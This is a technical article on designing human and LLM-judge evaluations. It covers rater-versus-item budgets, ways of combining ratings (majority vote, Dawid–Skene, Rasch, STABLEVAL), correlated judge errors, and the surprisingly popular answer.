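An evaluator has to estimate $\rho_1$ in a pilot. The PainterBench pilot, which covered 30 drawings, gave an estimate of 0.33 for creativity, which would have required seven raters. Because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.21, and recruited 12. Krippendorff's alpha for individual raters then fell from 0.31 in the pilot to 0.25 in the full study. The average of 12 raters still reached a reliability of 0.80, whereas by the formula the average of seven would have reached only 0.70.

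So individual raters can agree poorly while their average is quite reliable. But the formula counts everything outside the shared value as error, including real differences of opinion, so even a highly reliable average can be a middling score that few users would give. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and extra raters improve the average less when people tend to make the same mistakes. Reliability also depends on the items, because if all the drafts are about equally good, $S$ is small, and the same raters will look less reliable than they would on drafts of varied quality.

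### Many items or many raters

Most evaluations measure how good a system is on average, which doesn't require a dependable score for every email. Uncertainty in that average comes from the choice of emails as well as from the raters. With a budget of 300 ratings, an evaluator could have three people rate 100 emails or ten people rate 30. Published studies give conflicting advice about which is better, partly because they rest on different assumptions about who rates what.

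Suppose the variance between items is 0.5, the variance in how harsh raters are is 0.1, and the remaining variance of a single rating is 0.4. If the same $K$ raters score all $N$ items, the variance of the system's mean score is

$$\frac{0.5}{N} + \frac{0.1}{K} + \frac{0.4}{NK}$$

If every item has its own fresh set of raters, harshness averages out over all $NK$ people, and the variance is

$$\frac{0.5}{N} + \frac{0.1 + 0.4}{NK}$$

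The table shows the results for three ways to spend 300 ratings.

| Design | Same raters for every item | Fresh raters for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 1 rating each | 0.103 | 0.0033 |
| 100 items, 3 ratings each | 0.040 | 0.0067 |
| 30 items, 10 ratings each | 0.028 | 0.018 |

When the same three people rate everything, a harsh rater lowers a third of the scores, and adding more emails doesn't reduce the effect. Differences in harshness account for 0.033 of the 0.040 variance. Using ten raters reduces that part to 0.010, which improves precision more than having fewer emails hurts it. The best split for these variances is about eight raters and 37 emails.

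With fresh raters the order reverses, and one rating per email is best. The evaluator has already averaged harshness over 300 people, so the number of emails matters most. Fresh raters also give a smaller variance in every row, but the evaluator must recruit and train 300 people instead of three or ten. Most real projects fall between the two columns, because each rater rates a batch of emails.

The calculation changes again when comparing two systems. If the same people rate both systems' drafts of the same emails, each rater's harshness cancels out and the $0.1/K$ term disappears, which favours using more emails. The term returns if raters respond differently to a system's style. A rater who dislikes bullets will give lower scores on every email to a system that always uses them, and only adding raters can average that out.

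### Simulations that favour more raters

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this choice with simulations based on real ratings. They simulate a panel of people, a model A whose answers follow the same distribution as the people's, and a model B that is the same except for added random error. They then find how many items and ratings a statistical test needs to detect that A is better.

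Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, applied the method to numerical ratings. They found that even with 1,000 items, a test needed at least 25 raters per item when it measured each model's average distance from people's mean rating. When they counted the items on which model A was closer to people than model B, extra items helped more than extra raters. A small change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer, so making that average more precise helps less.

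Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, turned to ratings in categories, and Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, presented the results as practical advice. The data came from four collections:

- Toxicity: 107,620 social media comments, rated by 17,280 people.
- DICES: 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code: 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
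- Jobs: 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each. The study used two of its questions as separate datasets.

Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if evaluators divide them well. This advice depends heavily on the metric. When they scored models by how often they matched the most common human answer, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When they used total variation, which compares a model's whole spread of answers with people's, the best number was between 40 and 240 raters per item.

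Those last figures come with total budgets of 250 to 1,000 ratings, so the best designs had between one and about eight items. So few items can be enough in a simulation where random error makes model B worse on all kinds of items. But a real email assistant might fail only on emails that contain a deadline, and an evaluator with six emails could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of error or check the results against newly collected ratings. The best number of raters also depends on the statistic. Using 40 to 240 raters per item gave the smallest p-values, while using one to eight gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation. I think the advice to use more than ten raters is sound for measuring the spread of opinion, but is weak grounds for cutting the number of items to a handful.

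Both studies also treated every rating as coming from a new person, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption and tracked who had rated what. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had worked through a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect a model with 30% of its responses scrambled on seven of the eight metrics. When it accounted for them, four of those metrics needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. The study tested no budgets between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase is approximate. Smaller gaps between models required more ratings. With 20% of responses scrambled, the metric based on matching the most common human answer needed 5,000 ratings instead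 of 2,500.

Tracking raters also raised the best number of raters per item for some metrics, which is consistent with the variance formula. For the average distance between the model's and people's answer distributions, the best number rose from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data and from 40 to 100 on DICES. Evaluators therefore need to store a persistent, anonymous identifier for each rater, because without one they can't tell how much of the apparent precision comes from counting the same person's habits many times.

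### A translation study that favours more items

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend the opposite, which is to collect one rating per item and rate as many items as the budget allows. They used 181 documents, which 15 systems had translated into German and 13 systems had translated into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score. Three translators from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese rated each document.

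The researchers simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings and measured how often a second study confirmed the first. A pair of studies counted as stable only if every significant difference between systems in the first was in the same direction in the second. For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

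The study's design explains much of this. The same translator rated every system's version of a document, so a translator's harshness affected all the systems and largely cancelled out when they were compared. This roughly doubled stability for German compared with assigning translations freely. The translators were also trained experts, and the goal was to rank systems by average quality, not to describe how opinions vary. Riley and colleagues had only three ratings per item, so they compared one rating with two and could not test ten or more. They warn that their advice may not apply to other tasks or to raters without expertise.

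Their data also show that agreement on single items can reveal little about a ranking. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the systems, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On single documents, it averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that two translators shared, it was 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. The Chinese translators therefore agreed less than the German translators about individual documents but more about which systems were better overall. The researchers note that a stable ranking can still be wrong if the method that makes it stable also biases it.

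To design the comparison of the email assistants, an evaluator can first run a pilot in which eight or ten people rate both systems' drafts of the same 30 emails. The pilot gives rough estimates of how much the gap between the systems varies from email to email and from rater to rater. If raters largely agree about which system is better overall, the evaluator should spend most of the remaining budget on new emails, with one or two ratings each, but if the gap depends on the rater, the evaluator should spend it on more raters. If the company wants to know what share of users would reject a particular draft, that draft needs dozens of ratings, because with only ten, an even split has a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

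## Combining ratings by vote, by average and by a model of each rater

Suppose three raters check a shortened email against written guidelines. One marks it "good" and the other two mark it "bad". The evaluator needs one label for the email, and eventually one score for each email assistant. The evaluator can usually treat the raters' disagreement as error, because they are applying a shared standard and not giving their own preferences.

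### Majority vote and the mean

*Majority vote* picks the label that most raters gave. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, the majority of five 84% and the majority of eleven 92%. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of eleven is right 37% of the time.

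Because every vote counts equally, a few weak raters can outvote a good one. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the two weaker raters. The vote also discards the margin, so 3–2 and 5–0 splits produce the same label.

The usual way to combine scores is to take their mean. This works well when raters are about equally precise and all score the same drafts, so that differences in harshness don't affect the ranking. One extreme score can still move the mean a lot. A *trimmed mean* guards against this by dropping the highest and lowest scores.

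Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared several such rules on panels of five LLM judges. The judges scored news summaries, chatbot replies and translations that people had also rated, and Ahn tested each rule on samples of 50 items and on the full datasets. The trimmed mean tracked the human ratings slightly better than the plain mean in five of the six comparisons. Ahn also proves, for a simple model of scoring, that weighting the judges has no advantage over the plain mean when they are equally reliable. When their reliability differs, a method that learns weights needs enough items to estimate them well enough to beat the mean. Halving the relative spread in reliability about quadruples the number of items needed.

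A plain majority vote may be enough. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used one to combine labels from eleven language models, partly because earlier studies had found that majority vote beat more complicated models when there were 10 to 20 fairly good raters. In that situation, a complicated model can improve little on the vote, and the differences in skill it estimates can be noise.

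### The Dawid–Skene model

When raters differ in skill, the evaluator wants to give the better ones more weight but has no correct answers to score them against. The obvious substitute is to score each rater by how often they agree with the majority. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested a vote weighted this way on simulated raters, and with three votes per item it gave exactly the same results as an unweighted vote. This is probably because each rater's own vote made up a third of the consensus used to score them, so even bad raters scored well.

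Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had the same problem with patient records, where doctors' notes conflicted and nobody knew the patient's true response. They estimated the true responses and each doctor's error rates together.

The model has three parts. Each item $j$ has a *latent label* $z_j$, which is the true label that nobody observes. A share $\pi_k$ of all items has the true label $k$. Each rater $i$ has a *confusion matrix* $C_i$, a table in which the entry $C_i(k,l)$ is the probability that the rater reports label $l$ when the true label is $k$. The model also assumes *conditional independence*: among items with the same true label, one rater's answer reveals nothing about another's. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

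$$P(z_j = k \text{ and the ratings of } j) = \pi_k \prod_i C_i(k, y_{ij})$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $i$ gave item $j$, and the product covers the raters who rated that item.

If we knew the confusion matrices, we could work out the labels, and if we knew the labels, we could work out the confusion matrices. The *EM algorithm* (short for expectation–maximization) starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two. The E-step uses the current matrices to calculate the probability $q_j(k)$ that item $j$ has the true label $k$:

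$$q_j(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_i C_i(k, y_{ij})}{\sum_c \pi_c \prod_i C_i(c, y_{ij})}$$

The M-step then uses those probabilities to estimate the matrices and label shares again:

$$C_i(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_{ij}=l} q_j(k)}{\sum_{j} q_j(k)}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} q_j(k)$$

The first formula covers only the items that rater $i$ rated, while the second covers all $N$ items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure" in their abstract, though a modern computer usually finishes in seconds.

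Here is one E-step for the draft with one "good" and two "bad" ratings. Suppose that half of all drafts are good. The rater who said "good" is right 90% of the time, whatever the true label, and the two who said "bad" are right 60% of the time. The two products are

$$\text{good: } 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.072, \qquad \text{bad: } 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$$

and the probability that the draft is good is $0.072/(0.072+0.018) = 0.8$. The majority vote says "bad". It would take six raters of 60% accuracy to outweigh the one of 90%, because with five the probability of "good" is still 0.54.

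In the next M-step, this draft counts as 0.8 of a good draft and 0.2 of a bad one. Suppose the first rater has rated 100 drafts whose probabilities of being good add up to 60. If the drafts this rater called "good" contribute 54 of the 60, the new estimate of how often the rater recognises a good draft is $54/60 = 0.9$.

The share of good drafts matters as well. If only one draft in five were good, the same three ratings would give a probability of exactly 0.5.

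The confusion matrix also records more about a rater than a single accuracy figure would. A strict rater might mark every bad draft "bad" but also mark half the good ones "bad". A "good" from this rater means the draft is good, while a "bad" only doubles the odds that it is bad. A rater who says "good" 90% of the time regardless of the draft gets no weight, because the answer is equally likely whether the draft is good or bad. Even mistakes can be informative if they are regular. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, had crowd workers label the meaning of words in sentences. When one worker chose the first dictionary sense of "help", the true label was often the sixth.

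How much Dawid–Skene improves the labels depends on the raters. In the retail simulation, which used five good raters, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong, it labelled six to seven percentage points more of the items correctly than majority vote. This advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the two bad raters, and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when raters missed one label more often than they wrongly applied it.

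*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports results from real crowd workers on three tasks with known answers, so their mistakes can be counted.

| Task | Items | Raters | Errors, majority vote | Errors, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bird photographs | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
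| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The seemingly large improvement on the photographs amounts to only ten pictures. Modelling the raters is also not always safer than taking a vote, since some methods in the same comparison did far worse than the vote. One, designed for raters who label every item, got 49% of the sentence pairs wrong, about the same as tossing a coin.

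### How accuracy can be learned without an answer key

Even without knowing any right answers, an evaluator can find out who is right from how often raters agree with one another, as in the cultural consensus model of Romney and colleagues.

Suppose there are two labels and rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever label is true. The rater's competence in that model is then $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, and the equation for $m_{ij}$, the share of items on which two raters agree, becomes

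$$2m_{ij} - 1 = a_i a_j$$

With three raters there are three such equations and three unknowns, so we can solve for each rater:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2m_{12}-1)(2m_{13}-1)}{2m_{23}-1}}$$

The 90% rater agrees with each of the 60% raters on 58% of drafts, while the two weaker raters agree with each other on 52%. The formula then gives $a_1 = \sqrt{0.16 \times 0.16/0.04} = 0.8$, so $p_1 = 0.9$. It gives the good rater a higher estimated accuracy because the other two agree with that rater more often than with each other.

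The calculation needs three things, the first of which is overlap between raters. Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, so their ratings alone can't show which of them is better. For the full model, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain that three raters are enough if they share plenty of items and their confusion matrices are non-singular, which roughly means that each rater's answers help distinguish every label from the others.

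Raters don't all have to rate every item. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that it can be enough for pairs of raters to share some items, provided some of the raters are reliable. Since nobody knows in advance which raters those are, the paper suggests assigning work so that every pair shares some items. When two raters share none, the method in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) can infer how often they would give each combination of labels. It uses two other raters who share items with each other, one of whom also shares items with the first rater and the other with the second.

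The evaluator also has to assume that most raters are better than chance. Three raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% agree, pair by pair, exactly as often as three with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, so the evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone which accuracies are correct.

Finally, raters must make their errors independently. If the two weaker raters shared a misunderstanding and agreed on 80% of drafts, the same formula would put their accuracy at 89% and the good rater's at 60%.

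### Signs that the model has failed

Swapped labels are the easiest failure to spot, because the model then estimates that most raters are usually wrong, or that nearly all the drafts people called "good" are bad. Starting from the majority vote usually prevents this, as does adding a few items whose label nobody disputes, such as a draft that leaves out the whole email. With more than two labels, the evaluator should check that most raters' confusion matrices have their largest entries on the diagonal, where the reported and true labels match. None of these checks will help if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose, though Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of this in any data they collected.

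The results of EM can also depend on its starting point. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. A sensible precaution is to run it from the majority vote and from perhaps 20 random starts, then compare the fits. If two runs fit almost equally well but disagree about many labels, the data don't determine those labels. In the three tasks with known answers, better starting points changed the error rate by less than half a percentage point, so the starting point may not matter much when there are plenty of overlapping ratings.

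Sparse data are the most common problem in small evaluations. In the three-rater example, the calculation must distinguish 52% agreement from the 50% that coin tossing would produce. With 100 shared drafts, the standard error is five percentage points, so the observed agreement could easily fall below 50%, which would put a negative number under the square root. The evaluator would need about 2,400 shared drafts to tell the two rates apart reliably. More accurate raters make this much easier, because raters who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of drafts.

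A rater's confusion matrix is harder to estimate when the scale has more points, and on a five-point scale it has 20 numbers to estimate. Ahn found that with samples of 50 items, Dawid–Skene's scores tracked human ratings less well than the plain mean on all three datasets, but did better than the mean on all three full datasets, which had 360 to 19,725 items.

Small samples also produce false certainty. If a rater has never called a bad draft "good", the model estimates the probability of that mistake as zero. A single "good" from this rater then rules out the possibility that a draft is bad, whatever the other raters said. Adding a small fraction of an imaginary rating to each cell of the matrix, as Passonneau and Carpenter did, avoids the zeros. A simpler alternative is the *one-coin* version of the model, which estimates a single accuracy for each rater.

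A label can be wrong even when the model gives it a high probability. Passonneau and Carpenter collected 20 to 25 labels for each of about 1,000 sentences per word. For 42 of their 45 words, the model gave the chosen label a probability above 99% on at least 80% of sentences. Trained students had often disagreed about the same words, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for 20 of them. The crowd may well have done better than the students, but the model's probabilities assume independent errors, and the same confusing dictionary entry can mislead 25 people. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies the model to four AI readers of administrative texts and states that, without outside labels, the model can recover at best the readers' consensus.

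### Separating quality from severity in graded scores

Dawid–Skene ignores the order of a rating scale. It treats a 4 and a 5 as two unrelated labels, just like a 1 and a 5. For graded scores, a better starting point is often the *many-facet Rasch model*, a standard way to analyse exams that people mark. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used it to adjust their ratings of news summaries. It estimates the chance of each score from the quality of the output, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater:

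$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \mu_j - b_d - s_i - t_{ik}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the quality of output $j$. The term $b_d$ is larger for a criterion on which high scores are rare, and $s_i$ is larger for a harsher rater. The threshold $t_{ik}$ is how hard it is to move rater $i$ from score $k-1$ to score $k$. Simpler versions use the same thresholds for all raters, but separate thresholds can reveal a rater who sticks to the middle of the scale.

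Suppose a draft's quality, minus the criterion's difficulty and the threshold for a 4, is 1. Subtracting a lenient rater's severity of −0.5 gives 1.5, so when choosing between a 3 and a 4, this rater would give the 4 about 82% of the time. A harsh rater with a severity of 1 would do so 50% of the time. A 4 from the harsh rater is therefore stronger evidence of quality.

The model can compare drafts that different people rated only if the raters' work overlaps. If no rater or email links two batches, the model can't distinguish worse drafts from harsher raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with overlap between the sets of outputs that people rate.

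Their own data had less than that. They analysed 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, including people and various language models, and many summaries had only one rater. Among the language models, T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest raw average. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including the one who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored the model that now ranked first.

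The new ranking of those systems is not reliable, though. The researchers fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a version that included all 19. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so a difference between two sources may partly reflect the fitting. Some raters also seemed harsh on one source and lenient on another, often based on very few ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

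An evaluator who uses the model should check that it fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries and lists useful checks: how far actual ratings fall from predicted ones, whether the estimates separate good summaries from bad ones by more than their margin of error, and whether raters used every score on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when the fit is poor, evaluators should question the items, the raters or the quality being measured rather than switch to a more flexible model. For example, a rater whose scores the model predicts badly may be judging politeness while the others judge completeness.

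The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may differ between subjects and drift during a session. Randomising the order of the drafts keeps drift from favouring one system, and comparing each rater's early and late scores shows whether severity drifted.

If every rater scores every draft, correcting for each rater's severity improves the combined rating very little. Ahn tested a version of AGORA that modelled only how each LLM judge used the scale. Its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.009 higher than the plain mean's. The full method's correlation was only 0.005 to 0.027 higher than the mean's, and most of that improvement came from giving more weight to judges whose scores followed quality closely, which the standard Rasch model doesn't do.

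### Expected credit and stable rankings

Most evaluators want a score for each system more than a label for each draft. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), use the Dawid–Skene model but skip the last step of choosing the most probable label. Each item instead gets its *expected credit*:

$$\text{credit}(j) = \sum_k q_j(k)\,v(k)$$

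where $v(k)$ is the value of label $k$, for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. A system's score is the average credit of its items. A draft with an 80% chance of being good earns 0.8 instead of 1.

The difference is largest for doubtful items. Suppose every draft from one assistant has a 55% chance of being good and every draft from another has a 45% chance. The assistants score 100% and 0% with hard labels, but 55% and 45% with expected credit. Removing one rater is unlikely to change either expected-credit score much.

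Bonagiri and colleagues measured this kind of stability by repeatedly dropping some of the raters, ranking the systems again and recording how much the ranks moved. The table shows the average standard deviation of a system's rank, so lower figures mean more stable rankings.

| Dataset | Systems | Pairwise agreement | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 53% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
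| QAGS (accuracy of news summaries) | 2 | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 84% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 69% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL helped most on MT-Bench, where 65 raters gave about seven ratings per answer and often disagreed. Yet with all the raters included, it ranked the six chatbots in the same order as majority vote, though it changed their scores. The score of Vicuna, an open chatbot, rose from 0.48 to 0.62, so anyone who reports such a score as a success rate needs to say how they combined the ratings.

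The paper attributes the lack of any gain on QAGS and ConvAbuse to high agreement. That is plausible, but each dataset had only two systems to compare, and their scores were so far apart that no reasonable method would have reversed their order.

On the medical summaries, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than the vote. The dataset had only 78 ratings from two raters, too few to estimate how reliable each rater was. The choice of method changed the rank of five of the six systems, so none of those rankings is very trustworthy.

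A weakness of the MT-Bench result is that an answer's label depends partly on its opponent. The raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted each win, tie or loss into "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect". Other ways of converting ties changed the order only once, when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped places, but statistical models made for pairwise comparisons, such as Bradley–Terry, avoid the conversion.

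A stable method isn't necessarily accurate, since one that ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In simulations with known answers, ordinary Dawid–Skene with hard labels estimated systems' scores more accurately than STABLEVAL in every setting. With only three ratings per item, STABLEVAL's average squared error was 0.0057, worse than majority vote's 0.0048, although the paper's text says that STABLEVAL consistently beat majority vote. In the same test, STABLEVAL did better than majority vote with five or more ratings per item. All three methods nearly always ranked the simulated systems correctly. Even when 40% of the raters were adversarial, majority vote had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%.

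### Choosing a method

Majority vote is a good starting point for labels, and the mean or trimmed mean is a good starting point for scores. These methods are enough if everyone rates the same items and no rater disagrees with the others much more than the rest do. They are also the safest choice with two raters or only a few dozen items, because that is too little data to tell who is reliable.

For graded scores, the many-facet Rasch model is a good fit if different people rated different but overlapping sets of items. If everyone rated every item but some raters' scores follow quality much more closely than others', a model that learns how much weight to give each rater, such as AGORA, is a better fit.

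Dawid–Skene is a good choice for labels if at least three raters overlap and they differ clearly in accuracy or in the kinds of mistakes they make. Each rater should also have rated about 50 items of every true label. Even if we knew the true labels, 50 items would only let us estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 11 percentage points. If just 5% of drafts are bad, each rater would have to rate 1,000 drafts to see 50 bad ones, so it is better to add more bad drafts to the batch or use the one-coin version. For scoring whole systems, it is worth calculating expected credit as well as hard labels, and dropping raters at random to see whether the ranking holds.

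The evaluator should report the simple vote or mean beside the results of whichever model they choose. If both put the systems in the same order, the ranking doesn't depend on the model. If they don't, the evaluator should find the raters whose weights changed the order and read some of the drafts on which those raters disagreed with the others. The weights alone can't show whether those raters were careless or held a minority view.

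## When most raters are wrong together

Majority voting reduces error because of the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, $k$, vote on a question with two possible answers. If each voter is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

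When $p$ is above one half, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. For nine voters who are each right 68% of the time, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 19.2%, 27.2%, 24.8%, 13.2% and 3.1%, which add up to about 87%.

Real raters rarely make errors independently. Nine people who skim the same dense paragraph will tend to miss the same sentence, and nine more who skim it will tend to miss that sentence too.

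### The effective number of raters

Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The variance of the average of $k$ raters is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

The *effective number of raters* is how many independent raters would give an equally precise average:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0, this is $k$, and if $r$ is 1, it is 1. It approaches $1/r$ as the panel grows. To estimate $r$, an evaluator needs a set of items with trusted labels. They mark each rater's answers as right or wrong, correlate the marks for every pair of raters, and average the correlations.

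*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main one, MNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the most common human label. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, has pairs of AI responses with a fixed right answer.

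On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ independent ones. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the number above about 2.6.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective number | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted by accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
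| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The MNLI judges were right about 68% of the time on average. The prediction for independent judges is higher than the jury theorem's 87% mainly because MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them.

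Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and that prediction, even though the accuracy weights came from known labels. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but an evaluator would need labels to identify that judge.

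Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Telling the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the mean correlation, to 0.46.

A made-up panel shows how this can happen without any judge influencing another. Suppose 72% of items are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and each judge is right on 86% of the ordinary items and 21% of the misleading ones. Each judge is right 68% of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors is 0.39. A majority vote of nine judges gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy is 72%. A thousand judges would also score 72%. These numbers closely match Kohli's MNLI panel, though many other patterns of error could produce them.

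Judges can also be wrong when they all agree. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculated that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

However, the reference labels are a human majority, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of those the most common human label had less than half the votes. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

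Kohli gives higher effective numbers for people: 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than following particular people across items. These figures are for panels of ten, and the same formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 for nine people. A bigger problem is that the reference answer is the majority answer of the same 100 people. The data therefore can't contain items on which most people agreed on a wrong answer, and such items would make human errors look correlated. This makes the comparison weak evidence that people are less prone than LLMs to shared mistakes.

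These judges are old models, and all the tasks had fixed options, so the correlation may be different for current models rating open-ended drafts. An evaluator can measure it without a huge labelled set, because Kohli's estimates settled after 200 to 300 items.

### The surprisingly popular answer

People who notice a common mistake often know that it is common. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The *surprisingly popular* answer is the one whose vote share exceeds its average predicted share.

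Suppose 100 raters compare draft X of the landlord email with the original and say whether it keeps everything important. Seventy overlook the missing deadline, say yes, and predict that 90% of raters will say yes. The other thirty notice it and say no, but they know how easy it is to miss and predict 80% yes. The average prediction for yes is

$$0.7\times 90\% + 0.3\times 80\% = 87\%$$

Only 70% said yes. The correct answer, "no", got 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 13%, so it is surprisingly popular.

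To see why this works, let $a$ be the share of raters who would say yes to a complete draft, and $b$ the share who would say yes to an incomplete one. Since some raters notice omissions, $a$ is larger than $b$. Raters know both shares from experience but don't know which kind of draft they have. A rater who thinks the draft is complete with probability $c$ therefore predicts

$$c\,a+(1-c)\,b$$

which lies between $b$ and $a$. If the draft is complete, the actual share is $a$, which is higher than the predictions. If it is incomplete, the actual share is $b$, which is lower. This holds even if most raters say yes in both cases. In the example, $a$ is 94% and $b$ is 70%. The raters who say yes think there is an 83% chance that the draft is complete, and those who say no think there is a 41% chance.

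Asking raters how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the model, two-thirds of people say yes to each question, and they are equally confident about both. But they predict, on average, that 81% of people will say yes for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, so the rule gets both right.

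Across 490 items in seven studies, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Other studies asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant, and asked gallery professionals and students how much artworks were worth. Most artworks are cheap, so the majority was too reluctant to call one expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but their majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. The rule corrected this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

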